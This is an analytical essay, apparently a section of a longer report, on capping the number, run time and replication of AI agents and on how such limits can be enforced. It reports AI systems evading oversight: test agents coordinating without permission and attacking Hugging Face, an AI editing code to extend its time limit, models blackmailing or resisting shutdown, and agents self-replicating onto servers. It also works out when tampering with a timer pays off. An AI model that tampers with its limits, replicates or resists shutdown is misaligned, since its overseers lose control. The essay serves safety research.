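Suppose one agent starts at midnight and the number of copies doubles every hour. After t hours there are 2ᵗ copies, so after ten hours there are 1,024. To find how much work they have done, add up the hours that every copy has run:

∫₀¹⁰ 2ᵗ dt = (2¹⁰ − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 1,480 agent-hours.

This assumes smooth growth. If all the copies instead doubled exactly on the hour, the total would be 1,023. Either way, about half of the work happens in the last hour, so a person who steps in at nine o'clock instead of ten prevents about half of it.

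If the number of copies is capped at ten, the population reaches the cap after about 3.3 hours, having done 13 agent-hours of work. Ten copies then run for the remaining 6.7 hours and add 67 agent-hours, for a total of about 80.

Slowing the growth can look just as effective. If the population doubles every two hours instead of every hour, the agents run for a total of 89 agent-hours in the first ten hours. The difference appears if nobody intervenes.

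| Rule | Copies running after 10 hours | Agent-hours in 10 hours | Agent-hours in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every hour, no limit | 1,024 | 1,480 | 24 million |
| Doubling every two hours | 32 | 89 | 11,800 |
| At most 10 copies at once | 10 | 80 | 220 |
| At most 80 agent-hours in total | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A limit on growth gives people time to act, so it is useful only if someone does. A cap on the number of copies works without anyone watching, but the copies do 240 agent-hours of work a day for as long as they run. A limit on total agent-hours does end the work, but it allows rapid growth first. If the number of copies doubled every hour, it would reach about 56 before the allowance ran out, a little under six hours after the start.

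The copies would run out of computers long before reaching the 24 million in the first row, so that figure is a calculation, not a forecast. The figures for the early hours are more realistic, and a limit on growth matters most then because there are still few enough copies for a person to stop.

### Numbers in place of ability

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems about as capable as people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

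The same reasoning works on a smaller scale for models that already exist. Training a model with N adjustable values on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N per token. If a copy processes v tokens a second and a year has S seconds, the computing that trained the model could run

6ND / (2N × v × S) = 3D / (vS)

copies for a year. The size of the model cancels out. For Llama 3.1 405B, with its 15 trillion training tokens, the answer at 50 tokens a second is about 28,500 copies. This is rough, because processors run less efficiently when they serve users than when they train, and long conversations cost extra. Still, anyone who can afford to train a leading model can also afford a large workforce of copies, and doesn't have to recruit or train any of them.

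How much extra copies can make up for limited ability depends on the task. If a copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a weakness in a system, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent copies will find one. But copies of one model tend to think of the same things, so their attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. On a job too long for any one run, the copies may all fall short, like the short runs without notes, unless they can share what they learn. If they can, they may do better than any of them could alone. METR found that this happened in the July tests, where some agents risked failing their own assignments to gather information for the rest.

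A sceptic could reply that most copies have nothing to do with one another. A thousand repair agents working for a thousand separate teams, for example, are not a population in Karnofsky's sense. This is a good reason to doubt a single cap on all the agents in the world, but it doesn't weaken the case for capping agents that work together or might find a way to.

### The same mistake everywhere

Copies of an agent share their model's flaws, so they can all fail at once. Imagine 1,000 repair agents, each working for a different team and each with a 0.1% chance of deleting that team's database on any given night. If their failures are independent, the agents delete about one database a night, and they delete more than five on roughly one night in 1,700. Suppose instead that all 1,000 share a flaw triggered by the same unusual calendar date. Then, on average, they delete nothing on 999 nights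 out of 1,000 and every team's database on the other night. The average loss is the same in both cases, but recovery services are not prepared for 1,000 requests in one morning.

A cap of 100 copies would limit that night's losses to 100. An operator could get much of the same protection by limiting growth instead, for example by starting ten copies an hour before the rest. This works if the flaw shows within the hour, as a deleted database would, but not if it is a security weakness that takes six months to surface.

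Identical copies also have an advantage, because an operator who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them and can fix it by correcting the stored model once. People make more varied mistakes, and a company has to correct them one person at a time. Shared flaws are therefore a stronger reason to limit copies of a new, little-tested model than copies of one that has been used for years.

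### Who watches a thousand agents?

A team with 40 hours a week for supervision can give each of ten agents four hours. With 1,000 agents, each gets less than two and a half minutes. An operator can double the number of copies in a moment, while hiring and training a second reviewer takes months.

In the investigation of the July tests, for example, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. At 30 seconds each, the messages and files alone would have taken one person about 73 eight-hour days. METR says the amount of data forced the team to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

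The number of AI supervisors can grow with the number of agents, but a supervisor built on the same model as an agent may share the flaw it is supposed to catch, and one built on a weaker model may miss what a stronger agent is doing. Someone also has to check the supervisors. Until they are more reliable, a sensible copy cap would depend on how many agents the available people can oversee, which will differ a great deal between a company that sorts photographs and one that moves money.

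### What would a cap have changed in July 2026?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and intended each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another without permission, exchanging 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents joined the attack gradually and that OpenAI learned of the attack about a week later, on 20 July. By then it had already wound down, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why the runs ended, but OpenAI can't have ended them in response to the attack, because it didn't yet know about it. The attack seems to have stopped because the runs ended, rather than because of supervision.

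If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all (METR says only "tens of thousands"), the 1,200 that made contact were 6% of the total. With a limit of 100 agents at once, the same share would have been six. Six agents could have tried far fewer approaches than 1,200, and the group might never have reached an outside company.

A cap would not have ruled out the attack, however. According to Forlini, one agent found the way in and hundreds were using it within hours. That agent might have been among the first 100. A small group can also do as much work as a larger one by running for longer, if nobody notices it. A hundred agents running for a week put in 16,800 agent-hours, the same as 700 agents running for a day. And if messages outlast the agents that wrote them, a later batch can continue from where an earlier one stopped, so a cap on how many run at once would slow the exchange without ending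 it.

The cap would also have caused long delays. If each group of 100 runs takes a day, 20,000 runs take 200 days. Safety testing in particular needs large numbers of runs. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million requires three million clean runs, which would take 82 years at 100 a day.

An alternative is to limit how many agents can affect each other, for example by running all 20,000 at once in 200 sealed groups of 100. OpenAI had in effect chosen a stricter version of this, with each agent isolated from the others, and the isolation failed. A cap on running copies is most useful as a second safeguard in case isolation fails. The cap could be higher than 100 and still help, since even a cap of 2,000 would have left far fewer agents to join in.

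### Can a model copy itself?

So far, someone has been able to refuse to run another copy of an agent. A model that could install itself on other people's machines would take that choice away. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies were already running elsewhere.

Pan and colleagues told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto a second machine, giving each ten attempts. They supplied the login details but no instructions on how to do it. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of attempts. One model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in 30%. They argued that OpenAI and Google had wrongly reported little risk from their own models because the companies' tests hadn't brought out everything the models could do.

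The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers provided a suitable machine and permission to use it, two of the hardest things for a runaway agent to get. They counted an attempt as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting, which doesn't show that the copy could make another copy, as it must for the population to keep doubling. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a September 2025 study that made the broader criticism that an agent's objectives, persistence and access to tools and networks matter far more to the danger than whether it can technically start another copy.

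AISI, the UK institute that built The Last Ones, uses its RepliBench tests to measure separate steps of self-replication: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

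An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages in a row would complete all of them 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time, so a score of 60% on separate tests doesn't mean a 60% chance of replicating. The agent would also have to avoid detection throughout. AISI considers current models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

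Those results predate the models of 2026. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that agents had broken into deliberately vulnerable test servers and installed working copies of themselves, some of which did the same to further servers. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The targets had one easy weakness and no defences. Few servers on the internet have processors powerful enough to run such models, and the researchers expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding ones that an agent can reach and break into. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the outcome much less frightening.

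Monitoring matters because a population grows only if copies appear faster than defenders remove them. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, accordingly grade models separately on how well they replicate and how well their copies persist. Let p be the chance that an attempt to make a copy succeeds, m the time an attempt takes, and L how long a copy survives. Each copy then produces on average

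R = p × L / m

new copies before somebody removes it. If R is below 1, the population dies out, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. At one attempt an hour and a 6% success rate, which is about what some of Palisade's longer chains achieved, defenders would have to remove each copy within about 17 hours on average. At 33%, the best rate for a model copying itself in those tests, they would have three hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. That figure would put R well above 1 even at the lower rate, if there were enough suitable servers, and at present there probably aren't.

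Efforts to slow replication therefore need to bring R below 1. Ordinary security measures can lower p and L, but a copy cap in the agent's instructions may have no effect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists, among the risks of self-replication, an agent that disregards resource quotas and instructions not to multiply.

### The red line since Beijing

In 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several red lines, which are things no AI system should ever do or be able to do. One red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out any system that could replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The line applies to new systems of similar or greater ability as well as to exact copies.

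Unlike a copy cap, the red line forbids even one unapproved copy but doesn't limit how many copies a company can approve. The wording also fits current practice badly. Read literally, it would forbid the repair agent from starting a helper at two in the morning, because the helper is another running instance and everyone who could approve it is asleep. Yet it might allow an agent to install a different model without approval, which is more worrying. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an openly available model instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 81% of the attempts it didn't refuse. The model it installed did much worse at the same task, so it arguably wasn't a system of similar ability.

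The Beijing line also concerns what a system is able to do. The 11 systems that replicated in the Fudan tests had probably crossed it already, because although a person had told them to replicate, they needed no assistance beyond a machine and a login. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. This version, which concerns what a system does, is easier to comply with, but the copies already exist by the time anyone detects a violation.

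*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing expressed enthusiasm for the statement. A later IDAIS declaration, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, called for developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines. In September 2025, a public appeal launched at the UN General Assembly urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The appeal offered a ban on autonomous replication as one possible red line but didn't insist on any particular one, according to *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article on the appeal.

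Companies have given replication less weight in their rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards in its safety policy, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model. There is a case for this, since replication does little harm by itself and both companies also assess hacking, which a model would need to spread. But the companies made these changes while models were getting better at replicating in tests. On Palisade's test, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

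Campaigners have also moved on to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published a year after the UN appeal it refers to, urges governments to limit self-improvement instead of copying. So does *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of advanced AI. The Beijing line had covered both copying and improvement in one sentence.

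Less than a month before the appeal's deadline, Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, was still calling for a global agreement and asking what exactly the limits would be and who would check them. A limit on replication would have to specify whether a helper, a hosted session or a different model that an agent installs counts as a copy.

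## Would an agent have reasons to exceed its limits?

Even a rule that defines exactly what counts as a copy can fail if the agent has a reason to get around it. Here, an agent has a reason to do something if doing it would raise the agent's score on its goal. Most goals are easier to reach with more hours, access or copies, so several researchers have tried to design goals that give an agent no reason to seek these extra resources.

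### An hour spent on the timer

Imagine that the repair agent fixes one fault an hour and that the harness will stop it in two hours. It could instead spend the first hour disabling the timer and then fix one fault an hour for as long as it liked. Let H be its planning horizon, the number of hours ahead that count towards its goal. If H is at least 2 and the agent leaves the timer alone, it fixes two faults. If it disables the timer, it fixes H − 1, so tampering is better when

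H − 1 > 2, or H > 3.

An agent that plans three hours ahead or less gains nothing by tampering with its limits, but one that plans a day ahead would fix 23 faults instead of two by doing so.

Good security lengthens the horizon an agent needs for tampering to be worthwhile. If tampering succeeds with probability s, and the operator otherwise stops the agent at once, the condition becomes s(H − 1) > 2. At a 10% chance of success, the agent expects to gain from tampering only if its horizon is longer than 21 hours, and at 1% only if it is longer than 201 hours. But an agent that plans indefinitely has a reason to try whenever the chance of success is above zero.

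Formal models often replace the fixed horizon with a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, so that a fault fixed t hours from now counts γᵗ as much as one fixed immediately. Leaving the timer alone is then worth 1 + γ, and disabling it is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Disabling it is worth more when γ exceeds about 0.62.

A short horizon gives less protection against copying than against running past a time limit. If the agent spent its first hour starting nine helpers, the ten of them would fix ten faults in the second hour. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has a strong reason to break a copy cap, even though it has no reason to tamper with the timer.

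In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study the same incentive across many possible goals. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over those goals. If each state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shut-down state averages 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one averages 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random draws. They prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, keeping options open is optimal for most goals.

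How far ahead an agent looks also matters. In their small example, going right leads to more options than going left, but the two are equally likely to be optimal if only the next step counts. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that agents that care little about the future might still tend to accumulate short-term power. The nine helpers are an example of such power.

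These theorems describe agents that always find the best plan for their goal, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend them to trained systems. The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different difficulty in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent may have several goals, and something that helps with one may conflict with another. A repair agent that also valued keeping to its timetable might leave the timer alone, depending on how much it valued the timetable. If it counted tampering as a loss of 20 faults, it would comply with a 20-hour horizon but not with a 24-hour one.

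### Filling a cauldron by one o'clock

One way to remove the incentive is to give the agent a goal it can finish. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI safety and mathematics, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because another paperclip always improves the result.

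Arbital's example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a broomstick floods the workshop after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Arbital adds a deadline of 1 p.m. and gives the broomstick a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then. The goal now seems bounded in every way, since it concerns one cauldron and one morning, and the score can't exceed 1.

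The broomstick may flood the workshop anyway, because its cameras or memory could be wrong and so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Say there is a 1% chance that the cauldron isn't full when it looks full, and each further bucket halves that chance. The kth bucket then raises the expected score by 0.01/2ᵏ, which is tiny but never zero, so a broomstick that maximises its expected score keeps pouring. The one o'clock deadline limits how long it pours but not how hard it tries, so it could make more broomsticks before then.

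A penalty for effort would help. If 0.0001 of a point were deducted for each bucket, the sixth would still be worth pouring, because it adds about 0.00016, but the seventh would not, because it adds only 0.00008. Extra effort may also carry risks, such as provoking people to interfere, which could outweigh a minute gain in certainty. But the designer would have to set the penalty correctly, or trust the agent to take those risks into account.

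Arbital prefers satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. A broomstick that needs an expected score of only 0.95 can stop at once if it is already 99% sure that the cauldron is full. But flooding the workshop would also meet that standard, and Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* says that a plan in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximiser might too. A satisficer therefore has no reason either to exceed its limits or to avoid plans that do. Arbital lists finding a goal that reliably produces mild effort as an open problem.

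### Helpers and the hours after the deadline

An agent with well-designed limits can still create helpers that don't share them. Arbital gives the example of an AI asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It might build a second AI that paints the cars and then fills space with pink cars, and switching off the original AI would not stop the new one. Arbital therefore proposes an abort button that also stops whatever the agent has built, and suggests calling a plan abortable if people can quickly turn it into one with little further effect.

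Ending an agent's goal at a deadline removes its motive for long schemes, but also its motive to clean up after itself. If the repair agent's goal ends at six in the morning, the agent has no reason to care what happens afterwards. It might start a test program that fixes a fault by 5:50 and fills the company's disks by noon.

The designer could penalise side effects directly, but an agent that minimised them too literally might be dangerous. Arbital's example is an AI that paints cars pink and then edits people's brains so that nobody notices. Another approach is to keep the planner's horizon short and have a separate component check whether a one-day plan will have effects over the next year. The component only answers yes or no and doesn't help design the plan, so its longer horizon isn't used to pursue anything, though its answer is only as accurate as its forecast.

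### Lists of bounds

The separate questioner comes from a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he describes the list as principles for a "Bounded Thing" that does one job without destroying the world. The list first appeared in his fiction, where a civilisation called dath ilan works out how to build such a system in an emergency. Another user reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*.

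The list would bound every part of the agent's thinking as well as its final goal. A search would look for ten examples of something rather than all of them, and would end after five minutes if it had found nothing. Scores would run from 0 to 1, and the agent would ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.0001%. That rule might stop the broomstick from considering whether the cauldron was empty, once the chance of that had fallen below the threshold. Where possible, a separate instance would carry out each stage of a job and consider nothing beyond the end of that stage.

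Yudkowsky challenged readers to write lists of their own. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, proposed limiting the agent's effort by penalising it for every bit it flips while reasoning, at a rate that starts low and rises steeply. He also suggested limiting its reach by penalising it if its state became closely linked with distant parts of the world, such as the far side of the Earth.

Both lists describe how a safe agent would behave, but neither provides a way to train one. Yudkowsky (2017) had already explained in *Limited AGI* that more power and better thinking help with almost any subproblem, so designers would have to counter the incentive to seek them "all over the place". A general system also has no separate module for thinking about cars that designers could keep less capable than the rest. A harness can enforce some of these bounds from outside, for instance by ending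 any search after five minutes, but it can't easily detect whether the model is looking for an adequate answer or the best possible one.

### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether people need a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he describes advanced AI as a collection of services. Each does a particular kind of work, such as translating documents, designing circuits or helping to develop new services. A service uses bounded resources, delivers a result and stops, so it would not need a goal that outlasts the current job.

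The repair agent would become three programs, one to locate the fault, one to propose fixes and one to test them. The second would have no use for an extra night, because its work ends once it has proposed fixes.

Somebody could connect the services with a program that calls them in a loop and chooses each request to serve a distant goal. The result would act as a long-running agent, just as a chain of short runs with shared notes does. Drexler's model doesn't prevent this, and customers who want results without supervising every step will be tempted to do it. He argues that people can have the abilities without the risky arrangement, so they have a real choice. An inspector would also know where to look, because the long-term goal has to be in the program that connects the services.

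### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) introduces BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), an agent whose horizon ends before it can affect the outside world. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for every remaining step.

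The agent maximises only the reward it expects in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, every reward for that episode is final. Taking over the outside world would therefore earn it no extra reward. It would also have no reason to prolong its existence, because rewards in later episodes don't count towards what it maximises.

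The computer stores the rewards in its memory, so the agent might still consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored numbers. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent can't learn from experience whether its true reward is what the operator types or what the memory holds. Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. An explanation that tracks events outside the room should need more, so a large enough penalty on memory use should rule it out.

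They prove two main results:

- In the limit of many episodes, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions, and it consults the mentor less and less. This assumes that the true description of the world, and of how the mentor behaves, is among the possibilities it considers.
- As the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually plans as if it can't raise its reward by affecting the outside world. This also assumes that accurate explanations without that feature need more memory than the truth does.

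To support the memory assumption, the researchers compared ten simple simulated environments and found that successful agents tended to use larger neural networks in larger environments. They call this evidence preliminary. The other assumption makes the agent impossible to build as described, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

The proofs also don't show when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside to plan anything there. This is plausible, but they have not proved it.

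Readers raised other problems with an early version of the paper in a forum discussion, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that the agent would give answers that look good to the operator but may not be good. Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the truthful answer is yes, the agent has a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end its rewards. Cohen answered that people could safely adjust the setup until the answers improved, provided the agent had no ambitions outside the room. In the paper, he and his colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous answer.

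The room is the main obstacle to using this design for the repair agent. The design works because nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward before the episode ends. An agent that edits shared code and sends messages can affect the outside world within minutes. Even if its goal ended at six o'clock, it would have reasons at three to gain access or start helpers. A goal that ends with the run removes those reasons only if the agent's operating space is also tightly limited.

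### No preference between short and long runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for an agent that can work in the open and still accept being stopped. He considers an agent that can change the chance that somebody presses its off button. Thorstad explains Thornley's proof, which makes six assumptions about how the agent chooses. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left alone. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it will press the button itself.

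Thornley's solution is an agent that ranks runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. It would rather fix five faults than four in a four-hour run, and rather fix nine than eight in an eight-hour run, but it doesn't rank any eight-hour run above or below any four-hour one. This differs from rating two runs as exactly equal, because one more repair in the longer run would then make it the better one. If the agent has no preference between the two runs, it still has none after the extra repair.

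Suppose the timer will probably stop the repair agent after four hours, and disabling it would take an hour.

| Length of run | Faults fixed if the agent leaves the timer alone | Faults fixed if it disables the timer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 7 |

If disabling the timer raises the chance of an eight-hour run from 10% to 90%, an ordinary agent expects to fix 6.6 faults by tampering and 4.4 by complying, so it tampers. Thornley's agent compares only the figures within each row, and it complies because leaving the timer alone is better in both rows.

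The drawback is that the agent ignores useful information. A sensible worker with a 99% chance of having to stop after an hour would start with the quick repairs, but an agent that disregards those odds might begin a job that needs all eight hours. Thorstad argues that solutions of this type carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and that the evidence of danger may not be strong enough to justify it. Defenders can reply that an operator may gladly accept a worse schedule from an agent that doesn't resist its time limit.

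The design also covers only one of the four quantities, run length. In a run of any given length, ten copies fix more faults than one, so Thornley's agent would still have reasons to exceed a cap on copies and to widen its access.

Thorstad suggests that obedience may be simpler than Thornley's theorem makes it seem. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but drops them when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. That preference would explain why the agent obeys requests it receives, but the agent would still need a reason not to avoid receiving them, for example by muting the channel that carries them.

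### Agents that want to be switched off

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and propose agents whose final goal is to be shut down. The operator makes shutdown depend on finishing a job, so the agent does the job in order to be shut down and has no reason to seek extra running time. The mathematics of Turner and colleagues allows for such an agent, because an agent that values only the shut-down state has the most power in that state. Kulveit's list includes the same idea, with the condition that completing the task should be the simplest way for the AI to stop existing.

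That condition is hard to guarantee. If operators immediately shut down any agent that deletes a database, deleting one may be a quicker way for an agent to get shut down than fixing the fault. The agent might also threaten people until they switched it off. Although the operator would still lose the database in the first case, defenders can answer that such an agent at least stops once it is shut down, whereas one that seeks power may go on indefinitely. Thorstad likewise doesn't consider it a fault for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

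Restarting the repair agent is another difficulty. It runs every night, so if its goal is to stay off, it has a reason to sabotage its schedule or leave behind a helper that will. A goal of being off at six this morning would avoid that, but it would bring back the problem that the agent doesn't care what happens afterwards.

### Will training produce the intended goal?

All these designs assume that developers can give an agent the goal they have in mind. In a discussion on Arbital, a commenter relays an example from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, where it looked correctly placed in the camera images. The team seems to have fixed this by giving the system information about the robot's joint positions.

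The same could happen with a limit. An agent that always stops at six during training may have learned to stop at six, or to stop when the harness appears to be checking. Either behavior would earn the same reward until the agent ran in a harness that didn't check.

The commenter thinks developers should try to solve such problems mostly through learning, for example by having people reject plans with large side effects until the agent avoids them. The reply on Arbital is that tests on simple systems may not show whether this works, because failures may disappear as systems improve and successes may depend on test cases that closely resemble the training examples. For the repair agent, developers could at least vary the deadline, the job and how closely it appears to be supervised, and see whether it still stopped.

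### What language models have done

Current language models don't neatly match any of these designs, but some have acted against their limits. In 2024 the AI Scientist, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI to run experiments and write papers about them, ran into its time limit. Instead of making its experiment faster, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The limit was in the way of a task it had to finish, and it normally removed obstacles by changing code, so it didn't need any wish to survive to do this.

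Thorstad reviews several later findings. Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 4 would blackmail a fictional supervisor to avoid a shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models resisted shutdown to continue a task, in one case even when told to allow it. A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models it examined.

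Thorstad concludes that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but that this is weak evidence about what they would do in a catastrophe. The work by Schlatter and colleagues involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from one of thirteen models. But a time limit can fail in much more ordinary circumstances. An agent that misunderstands an instruction to stop, or puts its assignment first, will run past its limit just as an agent with a settled aim to keep running would.

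## What would it take to enforce the limits?

The main attraction of external limits is that they can stop an agent whether it misread its instructions or has a reason to exceed them, because the harness can simply stop sending text to the model. But the agent must not be able to change or disable the limit, and the limit has to cover every copy, every machine and every job the agents have started.

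### What any enforcement needs

The limit and the count checked against it have to be kept where the agent can't change them. Sakana's AI Scientist could try to extend its time limit because the limit was in code it could edit. Osogami's agents would have a similar weakness because they record their own steps.

Each copy needs its own identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) explains that existing labels aren't enough, because anyone can type an AI system's name into a request, and a user account doesn't distinguish between the copies that one user runs. If a company runs 50 repair agents under a single account and one starts deleting files, a service that can identify only the account has to block all 50 or none.

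Enforcing a limit across related agents requires a shared, current total. Suppose a company allows itself 50 copies and starts them at five a second, the fastest rate that Anthropic's hosted service accepts from one organisation. If the company's count is ten seconds old, it can start 50 copies too many before the count reaches the cap. A controller can prevent this by reserving a place under the cap before it starts each copy, so that two parts of the system can't both fill the last place.

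Any way of stopping an agent has to work without the agent's cooperation. According to the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, a Meta researcher had to run to her desktop computer to shut down an agent that was deleting her email and ignoring the messages she sent it. Her messages were only more text for the model to read, but shutting the agent down on the computer didn't depend on how the model responded.

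Finally, unfinished work needs a safe state. If a harness cuts off the repair agent halfway through rewriting a database, half the records may be in the old format and half in the new. Programmers usually avoid this by making such a change all-or-nothing, so that the database discards it if it doesn't finish. Where that isn't possible, the harness can refuse to begin a long step too close to the deadline. If the time limit is T and the longest step that must run to completion takes c, the last safe moment to begin it is

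T − c.

With a two-hour limit and a 12-minute step, that is 1 hour and 48 minutes after the start.

### Counting in the harness

On 28 October 2026, GitHub released a tool called Agentic Workflows for general use, as Rojas reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). A developer describes a job in plain English, such as sorting fault reports or writing tests, and a coding agent does it on GitHub's automation service. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, in a version from before the general release, gives these defaults:

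| What the tool limits | Default |
|---|---|
| Length of the agent's work in one run | 20 minutes |
| Length of other jobs in the same workflow | 6 hours |
| Agents that one run may assign to further work | 1 |
| Other workflows that one run may start | 1 |
| Agent jobs running at once on each AI engine | 1 |
| Wait between assigning one agent and the next | 10 seconds |

GitHub set the caps at one to prevent exponential growth. Three rounds of helpers then produce only four agents in all. Each agent may still start one more, so the cap doesn't end the chain. GitHub therefore also stops its automation account from triggering new workflows when the account opens an issue or posts a comment. Developers can raise the caps, but they can't switch off the ten-second wait.

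A developer can also set an expiry time after which a workflow can no longer start, for example 48 hours after its trigger. The tool checks the expiry time before the agent's job begins and doesn't interrupt a job in progress. A job that starts a minute before the expiry can still run for its full 20 minutes, so the workflow needs both the expiry and the 20-minute limit.

The agent has permission only to read. To open an issue or start another workflow, it submits a request to a separate component with permission to write, which checks the request against the caps before carrying it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes this component as a gateway between the read-only environment and the one with write permission. Because the gateway counts the actions, an agent can't lower the count by misreporting them.

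All of these protections depend on whoever configures the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that they don't cover workflows in which a developer has given the agent direct permission to write or has added custom jobs. GitHub also offers an optional limit on how often each user can start a workflow. By default, it exempts everyone who can already edit the code, so it protects reasonably well against strangers but not against a colleague's mistake.

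The harness can count steps, tokens and helpers, but only for the agents it runs. If the repair agent starts a program on another company's service, GitHub's 20-minute limit ends the agent's work but may leave the program running.

### Credentials that expire

A credential is a password, digital key or other proof that its holder has permission to use a service. An expiring credential has an end time, after which the service refuses it. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid early, which works only once every service that accepts it has been notified. If a service updates its list of revoked credentials every 15 minutes, an agent can keep its access for up to 15 minutes after the operator revokes its credential.

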